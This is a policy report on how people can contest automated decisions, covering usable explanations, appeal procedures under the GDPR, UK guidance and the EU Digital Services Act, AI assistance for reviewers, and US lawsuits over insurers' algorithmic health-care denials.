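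In practice the bank probably has no such figures, because it never collected rent records. The applicant has to explain why the evidence should change the result, and a person has to judge how much weight it deserves. This can take expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, on the reasonable assumption that vegans often lack iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, but may not realise that this undermines the prediction.

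Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that decision-makers who make the best use of extra evidence will, on average, make no more wrong decisions than before. This is only guaranteed if the threshold is 50%. A bank with an 80% threshold in effect treats a bad loan as four times as costly as a wrongful refusal, so more evidence could lead it to make more errors in total, though their overall cost wouldn't rise. The bank still has reason to consider the evidence, but its accuracy may not improve on every measure.

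### Starting a review and changing the result

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Under the triggering standard, a person needs to show only a serious possibility of error, and somebody should then review the case. Under the overturning standard, the evidence must be strong enough to change the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard.

It seems right that getting a review should take less evidence than getting a decision reversed, since people outside an organisation rarely have enough information to prove their case at the start. The odd result that the German applicant should have asked for more money and the 60–40 split between models would each justify a review but not a reversal. Proof that the car loan was repaid should be enough to overturn the refusal. If the benefits agency required that level of proof before agreeing to a review, the claimant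 would have to prove that a payslip she had never seen belonged to somebody else.

To help people find such evidence, Huang and Grote propose letting them run a limited number of test queries on the model. The person affected chooses the queries, so the organisation can't show only the explanations that suit it. The loan applicant could enter her real debt payments and see the result change to an approval. She could then repeat the original application with only her sex changed to male, to see whether that affects the result.

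The number of queries has to be limited because enough of them could let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A model might favour white men even if it treats white applicants and men no better than others in general, so a systematic test for discrimination has to check combinations of characteristics. With three characteristics, this takes seven queries even if each has only one alternative value, and with five it takes 31. Systematic tests are therefore a job for an auditor, but an individual can use a few queries to test specific suspicions.

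People may not know what to suspect. Behm, for example, knew about his bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people a case worker who knows the field and the model and can help choose the queries. For wrong data, they recommend the simpler step of asking people to confirm that their records are correct. If the benefits agency did this before it stopped a payment, the claimant could reject the namesake's payslip without an appeal.

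### A notice that people can use

In Thornhill's example of a reason too vague to challenge, a job applicant is told only that the employer considered "employment information" and so has nothing to investigate. If the applicant is told that the records showed four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, they can check the records, question how the employer applied the requirement, or argue that other work should count.

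The AP's draft contrasts two ways of refusing a loan. One tells the applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", which means nothing to anybody outside the company. The AP prefers a plain statement that the lender refused the loan, and that the amount requested had the greatest effect. This is much easier to understand, but it still doesn't show the applicant the other data or how close the decision was. For the applicant with the car loan, the bank could do better:

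| Part of the notice | Useless | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "You did not meet our lending criteria." | "We estimated your chance of repaying the loan at 72%. We lend only above 80%." |
| Data | "We used financial information from several sources." | "Your file shows an income of €2,500 a month and debt payments of €1,150. The payments include €500 for a car loan, as reported by your car lender in March." |
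| Effect | "Your existing commitments may have affected the result." | "Your debt payments lowered the estimate most. We would have approved the loan if they had been below €750." |
| Next step | "You can contact customer services." | "If a figure is wrong or we have missed something, tell us. A person who can approve the loan will review your case." |

The line about €750 serves both aims. Someone who does owe that much learns what to change before applying again, and this applicant sees that her actual payments are already low enough. The AP cites an Amsterdam judgment that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. It also recommends a short first page that people can click through for more detail. The bank should still put the figures on that first page, because people who don't suspect a mistake may never look further.

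### Gaming, cost and confidentiality

Organisations worry that people who know how a system works will manipulate it. This is a real risk in fraud detection, where a claimant who learned that frequent changes of address raise their score might stop reporting them. But the benefits agency can show claimants the payslips it relied on without revealing how the model treats addresses. Under the AP's draft, a concrete and demonstrable risk of manipulation can justify shortening an explanation but not withholding it entirely. The organisation must tell the person that it has left something out and why, and that they can complain to the AP or go to court. Paying off a debt in response to an explanation is not manipulation. Huang and Grote worry instead that well-off people are best placed to exploit what they learn, which could increase inequality.

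The cost depends on what the organisation provides. Putting a person's own data and the main reason for the decision in a letter should be cheap if the system already records them, as it must for appeals to work. Clear reasons may even save money, because people who can see that a decision is correct have less cause to challenge it. A case worker costs more, since an hour with each of the benefits agency's 350 appellants would take 350 hours, a third of the time the agency spends on reviews. Training 100 models is also a serious burden, since all would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability as the original.

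Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest means little without this evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds. That is plausible for a person's own data and for submitting new facts, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling doesn't require organisations to train extra models or let people run their own tests.

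Certifying that a model is safe wouldn't reveal an error in one claimant's file, such as a payslip that belongs to someone else. Some critics would nevertheless rather have independent experts certify models, much as regulators approve medicines, than explain each decision to the person affected.

The Court's solution on trade secrets prevents an organisation from simply declaring its model confidential. But it is slow, and few people would go to court over a phone contract costing €10 a month. Organisations can avoid most of these disputes by giving people information that isn't secret, such as their own data, where it came from and which parts counted against them.

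Other people's privacy can be harder to protect. The payslip that would prove that the benefits claimant is right contains personal data about her namesake. The agency could black out the namesake's home address and tax number and still show the claimant the employer's name and the amount, so that she could see at once that she had never worked there.

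## Handling a challenge from request to remedy

The benefits claimant whose file contains someone else's payslip needs a person to remove it and pay her the benefits she has missed. First, the agency must decide how she can request a review, whether she gets any money in the meantime, who reviews her case and what that person may consider.

Two sets of rules deal with these questions. The ICO's draft guidance covers human intervention after a solely automated decision in the UK. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people challenge online platforms that remove their posts, suspend their accounts or leave up content they have reported. Losing an Instagram account is different from losing a welfare benefit, but platforms decide tens of millions of these complaints a year and report the results.

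### Making the request

UK law separately lists the rights to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest a decision, but the ICO notes that people may exercise all three at once. An agency therefore has no good reason to turn away a letter because the writer named the wrong right. A letter containing only the sentence "I have never worked for this company" should be enough to start a review.

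A badly designed form can keep out important evidence. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that EU officials criticised Facebook and Instagram because users who complained couldn't attach documents, for instance to prove that a page was theirs. Meta has four months to carry out binding commitments to improve its system, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. That may be enough for a complaint about a deleted photo, but a claimant showing a year's earnings could have twelve payslips to attach.

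Many people also complain to the wrong body. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent organisation that hears disputes about six platforms under the DSA. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, but only about half fell within its remit and contained enough information (*Transparency Report*, 2026). A benefits agency can avoid much of this waste by accepting requests through any channel and forwarding them itself.

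The ICO wants organisations to consider the needs of the people they make decisions about. For people who struggle with forms, the agency could take requests by phone, read its note back to the claimant, and let a relative or welfare adviser act for them. Taking all 350 appeals by phone, at 20 minutes per call, would require 117 hours, about a ninth of the time the agency spends on reviews. Making requests easier would probably bring in more appeals, which is desirable because up to 2,000 people a year may have wrongly lost money.

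Organisations sometimes punish people for complaining too much. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for repeatedly making "manifestly unfounded complaints". YouTube accounted for over 90% of them. A benefits agency would do better to ask people who reapply what has changed, because claimants who fear a penalty may not risk a justified appeal.

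### Payment during the review

The ICO wants organisations to consider, when designing their process, how far people can reverse or reduce the effects of a decision within a certain time. This is a good reason to keep paying a benefit during the review, because a claimant who wins after three months gets the money back but may already have lost her home.

Suppose 210 of the agency's 350 appellants had their benefits wrongly suspended and each review takes a month. If the agency withholds payment during the review, 210 people go a month without money they were owed. If it pays everyone, it will have to recover 140 monthly payments, probably in instalments and not always in full. Paying everyone seems less harmful.

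However, paying during the review gives people a reason to appeal even when they know the suspension was right. If another 500 people appealed for this reason, the agency would wrongly pay out 640 monthly benefits and spend 1,500 more hours on reviews. It could limit this by paying only during a first challenge, or by stopping payment when it already has strong evidence of fraud. It could also announce each suspension two weeks ahead, so that a claimant can point out an obvious mistake before she loses anything.

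Other decisions need different arrangements. An employer can't give a rejected applicant the job during a review, but can delay filling the post. Letting a driver keep a licence during an appeal may put other people at risk, so a very fast review may be better than pausing the decision.

### Who reviews the case

The ICO's draft applies much the same criteria to reviewers as to case officers, including the power to change the decision. Reviewers should also have access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and the organisation should record how they reviewed the case. At the benefits agency, the record could list the documents the reviewer opened, the points the claimant made and the reviewer's answer to each.

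The officer who confirmed the suspension can correct an obvious mistake quickly, but shouldn't judge a dispute about their own work. A colleague with the same manager and targets is only slightly more independent. A separate unit whose manager isn't responsible for suspensions seems better. But 350 appeals take 1,050 hours, which is less than one full-time job, so a small agency may have to share reviewers with another public body.

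In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people will accept the power of AI systems more readily if they can get a credible second look, with impartial review and published timelines. Abiri also warns that a court-like procedure can't justify giving a private company that power in the first place.

Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" could mean much less than a person considering each case. In the second half of 2025, platforms decided at least 45.3 million complaints. Spending even three minutes on each would take about 3,000 people working full time. Ströbele Romero writes that Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to moderate content.

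The published reversal rates vary widely:

| Who reviewed | Period | Decisions | In the user's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, internally | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms that disclosed outcomes, internally | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies, as reported by platforms | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
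| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

The two-year figure comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard calculated the late 2025 figures from platforms' own reports. Google Search disclosed no outcomes for another 17.8 million complaints.

Outside bodies may rule for users twice as often as platforms do for reasons other than skill at finding mistakes. People took only about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally, and those may have been the strongest cases. Outside bodies also often rule for the user because the platform hasn't sent them the content. Without these default decisions, the share of Appeals Centre rulings that favor the user falls from 88% to 59%.

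Internal reversal rates vary widely by service and type of complaint. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions users complained about, YouTube 10% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 94%. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites a test by the organisation HateAid in which the share of successful internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Because of this variation, the figures can't show how much independence improves a review. The better argument for independence is that reviewers have less to lose when they contradict another department.

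### New evidence and the burden of proof

The ICO says the reviewer should consider any evidence the person provides as well as the data the system used. Sometimes the new evidence settles the matter immediately. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, describe how User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was over half at one platform and about 2% at another.

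The benefits agency could likewise have its data team immediately check whether the tax number on a disputed payslip is the claimant's. If it isn't, the agency can restore the payment without a full review. If the team finds nothing wrong, the case should go to the reviewer automatically, so the claimant doesn't have to ask twice.

If the facts remain uncertain, someone must bear the burden of proof. The agency stopped a payment it had been making and it holds the payslip, so it should have to show that the payslip is the claimant's. She can hardly prove that she never worked somewhere. But she may be the only one who has the tenancy agreement that shows who lives with her, so it is reasonable to ask her for that.

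People applying for something new usually have to show that they qualify. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and experts on nine other legal systems discuss a hypothetical applicant, Ms Tramp, who wants a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. A local authority refuses the licence after an AI program gives a negative opinion. In Germany, she would have to show that she was entitled to it. German courts investigate the facts themselves. They can't force either side to hand over evidence, but they may rule against a party that withholds it.

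Appeals Centre Europe uses a similar rule. If a platform hasn't sent the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions, mostly in cases about suspended accounts. But because platforms don't have to follow its rulings, many users won their cases without any practical result and complained to the Centre that the process had let them down.

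A default ruling also doesn't show that the user was right. In the fewer than 150 account cases where the Centre saw the content, it overturned only 35% of suspensions. A reviewer inside the benefits agency could use a more limited default. If nobody could produce the payslip within ten days, the payment would resume, but the agency could reopen the case if it later found the document.

### A fresh decision or a check for error

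A reviewer who asks only whether the officer acted reasonably could uphold the suspension, because the payslip had the right name on it. One who decides the case afresh would restore the claimant's payment.

Review bodies differ in what they can decide. In Ms Tramp's case, an Austrian administrative court would have to decide for itself whether she should get the licence. A German court would usually tell the authority to decide again, and would grant the licence only if no other lawful result were possible. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights, so arguing that a policy is unwise won't help a user much.

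The reviewer must also know which date to consider. Dutch courts in principle judge a decision as of the day the authority made it. Suppose a claimant did earn too much in March but lost the overtime in April. The suspension was correct, but the payment should now resume. A benefits reviewer should decide both whether the suspension was correct when it was made, which determines any back pay, and whether the claimant qualifies now, which determines future payments.

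### Reasons supplied after the decision

The authority told Ms Tramp only that granting the licence "would be contrary to the public interest". If she goes to court, officials might then try to provide proper reasons. The experts were predicting how courts would treat an invented case, but their answers show a real disagreement:

| Legal system | Could later reasons save the refusal? |
|---|---|
| China | No. The authority can't rely on evidence it gathered after the decision. |
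| United States | Probably not. The reasons must be the factors actually used. |
| European Union | Probably not. People need the reasons in order to decide whether to sue. |
| United Kingdom | Normally not. Later evidence may clarify the original reasons but not replace them, though a court might make an exception. |
| Austria | No, but the court decides the case itself and can hear new arguments for refusal. |
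| Germany | Not under current law, which bars full automation where officials have discretion. If the law allowed it, only the true reasons would count. |
| Italy | Sometimes. A court may accept an explanatory note, but could still annul the refusal, especially if the reasons have changed. |
| Netherlands | In effect, yes. The court can annul the refusal but leave its consequences in place. |

The Dutch approach avoids making an authority repeat a decision that would come out the same way. But under it, Ms Tramp could win her case and still have no licence, and she would have had to sue to learn why she was refused. The stricter approach gives authorities a reason to work out their grounds before they refuse anyone.

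When an algorithm is involved, the official who later writes the reasons for a decision may not know the true ones. For example, a benefits officer who confirmed a suspension without reading the file has no reasons of their own to report. In Germany, the authority would then have to find out why the algorithm reached its result. If the program was too opaque for that, the court would forbid the authority to use it for the new decision.

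An internal reviewer who makes a fresh decision may rely on new reasons. If the claimant proves that the payslip isn't hers but the reviewer notices undeclared savings, the reviewer should tell her about the savings issue and let her respond before deciding. The agency should say plainly in its final letter that the original reason was wrong and that it now relies on a different one.

### Deadlines

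UK organisations must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. They can take two months longer if the request is complex or the person has made several requests, but not because of a backlog. They must tell the person about the extension within the first month and explain the reason for it.

A single month of unusually high appeals can create a backlog that lasts for years. The benefits agency receives about 29 appeals a month. Suppose it has enough staff for 30, and a faulty software update causes 60 people to appeal in one month. Thirty appeals are left over, and the agency reduces that backlog by less than one appeal a month, so clearing it takes three years. At first, each new appeal waits about a month before anybody opens it, so the agency misses the legal deadline. With enough staff for 35 appeals a month, it would clear the backlog in under five months. The extra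 capacity would require 180 hours a year.

Outside bodies under the DSA normally have 90 days to rule, and Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored and is quoted by Ströbele Romero, wants Meta to face clear deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions as well. A deadline for the ruling is of limited use if the organisation can take as long as it likes to carry the ruling out. The benefits agency could promise to pay within five working days of a successful review, and to resume payments provisionally if it misses the deadline for deciding.

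### Correcting records and repaying money

If a claimant wins her appeal after three months without payment, the agency owes her the arrears as well as resumed payments. It should also cancel any debt or penalty that followed from the suspension. If she paid a late fee on her rent as a result, it seems fair to refund that too.

The records need correcting too. In one Appeals Centre case, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech. The Centre found that the post broke no rule, and TikTok followed its recommendation to restore the post and remove the "strike" from the account. The benefits agency should similarly detach the wrong payslip and mark the suspension as a mistake, so that it doesn't count against the claimant later. If the agency passed the false earnings figure to a housing office, it should send a correction. Somebody should then check that the money arrived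 and that the next month's score no longer includes the payslip.

### The route to an external appeal

If the claimant loses, the letter should tell her which outside body can hear the case, how to apply and by when. If the agency misses its own deadline, she should be able to apply to that body without waiting for the agency's decision. The agency should send that body its file, so that she doesn't have to assemble evidence the agency already has.

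Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, notes that dispute bodies under the DSA must be impartial and independent, and charge users nothing or only a nominal fee. Their rulings aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, one of these bodies, report that TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights thought right close to 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7% at Meta.

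An outside reviewer who can't enforce a decision may therefore help people less than a good internal one. For decisions about benefits, licences and other things people can't get elsewhere, the last stage should be a tribunal or court whose orders bind the agency.

### How people judge human and algorithmic review

Claimants may care who takes part in a decision as well as whether they win. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent property to holidaymakers. They then ran an online experiment in which 223 people read about a city that sends warning letters to owners suspected of illegal holiday lets. The scenarios varied in whether software decided alone or flagged a property for a civil servant to decide on, whether the software calculated a probability or applied rules, and whether it used public records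 or camera footage.

Participants rated the software and civil servant together as more able and more benevolent than the software alone, and further analysis suggested that they also rated the pair higher on integrity. They rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant was involved. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect by itself. Perceived ability and integrity predicted fairness ratings, but perceived benevolence did not once the researchers took the other two into account. Even with a civil servant, the average benevolence rating was slightly negative.

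Two earlier experiments found no significant difference between software alone and software with a human. In those experiments, the human supervised the software's decisions or handled cases where it was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because a civil servant in their study evaluated the software's output and made the final decision.

The experiment covered first decisions, not appeals, and participants judged a written description of someone else's case. They would presumably have given the same rating to a person who approved decisions without considering them, if the description had been the same. An agency can use such research to learn what people expect from a human decision-maker, but not to show that its own reviewers meet those expectations.

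The chance to object may matter in itself. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) suggests that people might either value an appeal more when a human is already involved, because somebody can act on what they say, or value it as a substitute when AI decides alone. If the first is right, an agency that removes its case officers could also make its appeals seem less worthwhile.

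### AI help for the reviewer

A reviewer spends much of each three-hour appeal reading the file, which a language model could summarise in seconds. The DSA allows such help, since it bars platforms only from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Colorado's August draft rules were stricter and barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review.

Software can put documents in date order, find every mention of an employer or calculate back pay with little risk, because the reviewer can quickly check the result against the source. A summary is riskier because it can leave out details that matter. For example, "Payslips show earnings from a second employer" may accurately describe the file but omit the address that proves the payslips belong to someone else. A reviewer who relies on that summary may repeat the case officer's mistake, even with access to the original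 documents.

If summaries saved an hour per appeal, the agency would gain 350 hours a year, but 14 claimants a year could lose if 4% of the summaries left out the decisive fact. Before it starts using summaries, the agency can measure how often they omit that fact by testing them on several hundred old appeals in which it already knows the decisive fact.

Software that recommends a result or rates the claimant's honesty recreates the original problem more directly, because it gives the reviewer another recommendation to contradict, which may rest on the same faulty data as the first. To help officials use their own judgement, Yurrita and colleagues propose giving them several kinds of information, and suggestions instead of a required outcome.

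Using a model to write the reasons can cause the same problem as the late reasons in Ms Tramp's case. The model could produce a persuasive letter with grounds that nobody considered, and the claimant would have no way to tell. The reviewer should therefore write down the grounds first and use the model only to make the wording clearer.

AI may be most useful after the reviewer has read the claimant's account and the main records and reached a provisional view. The reviewer could then ask it to search the file for anything that supports the claimant. If it finds a letter the reviewer hasn't read, the reviewer can open it, but a search that finds nothing shouldn't count as evidence against the claimant. The agency should also send the claimant any summary the reviewer uses, since she is most likely to notice what it leaves out.

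## Health insurance denials in the United States

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds, a clinician usually has to approve the refusal. The patient can then appeal, often to somebody outside the company, and some insurers must publish how many requests they refuse and how often they reverse those refusals. The sector therefore already has most of the safeguards the benefits agency would need. Even so, three of the largest insurers face lawsuits alleging that they let software make the decisions.

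### From request to denial

Insurers review treatment at three points to avoid paying for unnecessary care. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks for approval before treating the patient, who may go without care if the insurer refuses. In a continued stay review, the insurer decides whether to keep paying for a patient who is already in a hospital or nursing home. In claims review, the insurer decides whether to pay for treatment the patient has already had, and a refusal may leave the patient in debt. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes prior authorisation as one of the main tools for restraining costs in the US.

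Software can approve routine requests, match the codes on a bill, predict how long a patient will take to recover, or summarise a medical record. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly for tasks like these. In 2025, insurers took a median of about a day to respond to a standard request, although the rules allowed about two weeks, and KFF thinks technology probably explains some of that speed. An instant approval doesn't hurt the patient, so most rules restrict only automated denials.

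The most detailed figures on denials come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Before one of these insurers refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision.

If the patient appeals, the company must have a physician who had no part in the first decision reconsider the case. If the company still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Larger disputes can then go to an administrative law judge, a Medicare appeals council and a federal court. Patients whose nursing-home coverage is about to end can make a separate, fast appeal to an outside organisation.

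### Cigna's one-second denials

Cigna's PxDx system checks bills for treatment that patients have already had. If Cigna does not accept the procedure for the diagnosis on the bill, the system collects the claim for a company doctor to deny. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes a lawsuit in federal court in California alleging that doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

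Cigna has replied that PxDx uses no AI, only a long-established way of matching codes. It also says that PxDx helps doctors get paid faster and can't deny anyone care, because the patient has already been treated. The absence of AI makes little difference, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple list as easily as that of a neural network. A denial after treatment doesn't withhold care, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

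Cigna could defend some denials more easily than others. If a bill has the wrong code, there may be nothing medical to consider, and the treating doctor can correct the code. But denying a test as unnecessary is a judgement about the patient, and a reviewer cannot even open a medical record in a second.

In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed. Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026, so the alleged pace has not been proven.

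### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, manages care after hospital for the group's Medicare Advantage plans. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The lead example in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and the family paid for nearly a year of further care until Lokken died. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that it didn't cover the later care and that Lokken's side appealed, but denies the central allegations.

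The plaintiffs say that nH Predict in effect replaced the doctors. Potter writes that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the tool projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint alleges the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model. The plaintiffs took this allegation from an article in the health news outlet STAT.

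For a single patient projected to stay 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff would have more freedom in each case, but they would have to offset one patient's extra days by cutting another's stay short.

UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps staff and families plan care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The medical directors are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training at the company.

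Both accounts could be partly true. Physicians might have signed every denial while the coordinators, under pressure to match the projections, decided which cases reached a physician and when. The rule on who may sign a denial applies to the physicians, but the alleged target would have influenced the process before they saw the case.

The plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed, because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Letter from Defendants* (2025) argues that this wording tracks a Medicare regulation, so the Act should override these claims too.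 The judge declined to reconsider, but limited the claims to breaches of the plan documents.

The remaining dispute is whether the company provided the human decision-maker it had promised. According to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they had paid for. If a court accepts this, a member could presumably recover money even if the denial was medically correct.

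In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians, how the company's internal AI board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The court did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

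The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase doesn't isolate the software's effect.

No court has certified the case as a class action or ruled on the main allegation. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, postponed a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose other extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling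 Order*, 2026). The new defence relies on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a class action on nearly identical facts, according to Potter.

### What the Medicare Advantage figures show

The 2024 figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and include the share of denials that patients or doctors appealed. The latest figures, for 2025, cover only six large insurers and omit that share.

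| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All insurers, all requests | Six insurers with 69% of members, standard requests |
| Requests decided | Nearly 53 million | Not published |
| Denied | 7.7% (4.1 million) | 12% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not published |
| Appealed denials overturned | 80.7% | 67% |

The 2024 figures are from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* and a summary by the American Hospital Association, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). These figures include partial denials and partial reversals. The 2025 figures are from KFF's 2026 analysis of reports on insurers' websites.

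The two columns don't show that denials rose by half in a year, because KFF calculated the 2025 average differently. It weighted each insurer by its membership instead of counting every request equally. This should produce a higher average, since earlier KFF research found that insurers with more requests per member deny a smaller share of them.

In 2024, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals, at least in part. These reversals amounted to 9% of all denials, which means many patients had to wait for care that their insurer later agreed to cover.

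The 80% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, and it can't be applied to the other 3.6 million. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a determined doctor. Some of the reversed denials may also have been reasonable when they were made, because the doctor supplied a missing document only on appeal. The figures also include denials made without an algorithm, so they can't be used to compare software with clinicians.

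The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has the same problem. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials and won about 90% of those appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can't infer from those 18 cases how many of the other 9,980 patients should have received care.

A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the federal health department's inspector general reported on 250 denials of prior authorisation that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers, including physicians, found that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but if the same rate applied to the 4.1 million denials in 2024, hundreds of thousands of them would have been wrong.

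Reversal rates also depend on how the appeals work. In 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, against 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends a refused appeal to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. That is plausible, but insurers' own practices matter too. UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid despite the lack of automatic outside review, while Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage.

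### Signing a denial and considering the record

Some rules require only that a clinician sign a denial, while others specify what the clinician must consider. If a Cigna doctor did deny a claim in one second, that could satisfy the first kind of rule, but not a rule requiring the doctor to consider the patient's medical history.

Medicare Advantage insurers must have a clinician review denials. Federal regulations in force since 2024 also require them to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone.

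California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known state law. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent to evaluate the medical issue must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

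Other states have followed with wording of varying strength:

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires before a denial | Is a signature enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations | 2024 | Review by a qualified clinician, based on the patient's history and notes | No |
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A competent clinician considers the individual patient and decides | No |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make any part of the adverse decision | Possibly |
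| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software must use individual clinical information and may not itself deny care | Possibly |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for the denial | Possibly |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually, using independent judgement | No |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | A qualified human conducts a review involving a clinical peer, whose judgement AI can't supersede | Probably not |

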